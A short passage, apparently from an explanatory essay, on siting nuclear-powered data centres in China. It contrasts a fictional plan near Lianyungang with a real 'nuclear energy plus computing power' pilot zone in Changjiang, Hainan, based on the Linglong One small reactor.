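Planners worried about Lianyungang's history could also build elsewhere. In a real plan that resembles the fictional one, a Chinese nuclear company is exploring a "nuclear energy plus computing power" pilot zone in Changjiang, a county on Hainan island, where a small reactor called Linglong One is due to start commercial operation this year (China Daily, 2026). A company executive told the newspaper that such reactors can go wherever computing needs power. If so, planners will no longer have to put a nuclear-powered data centre beside one of the few large stations on the crowded coast, and residents of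 a city like Lianyungang will have much less influence over it.
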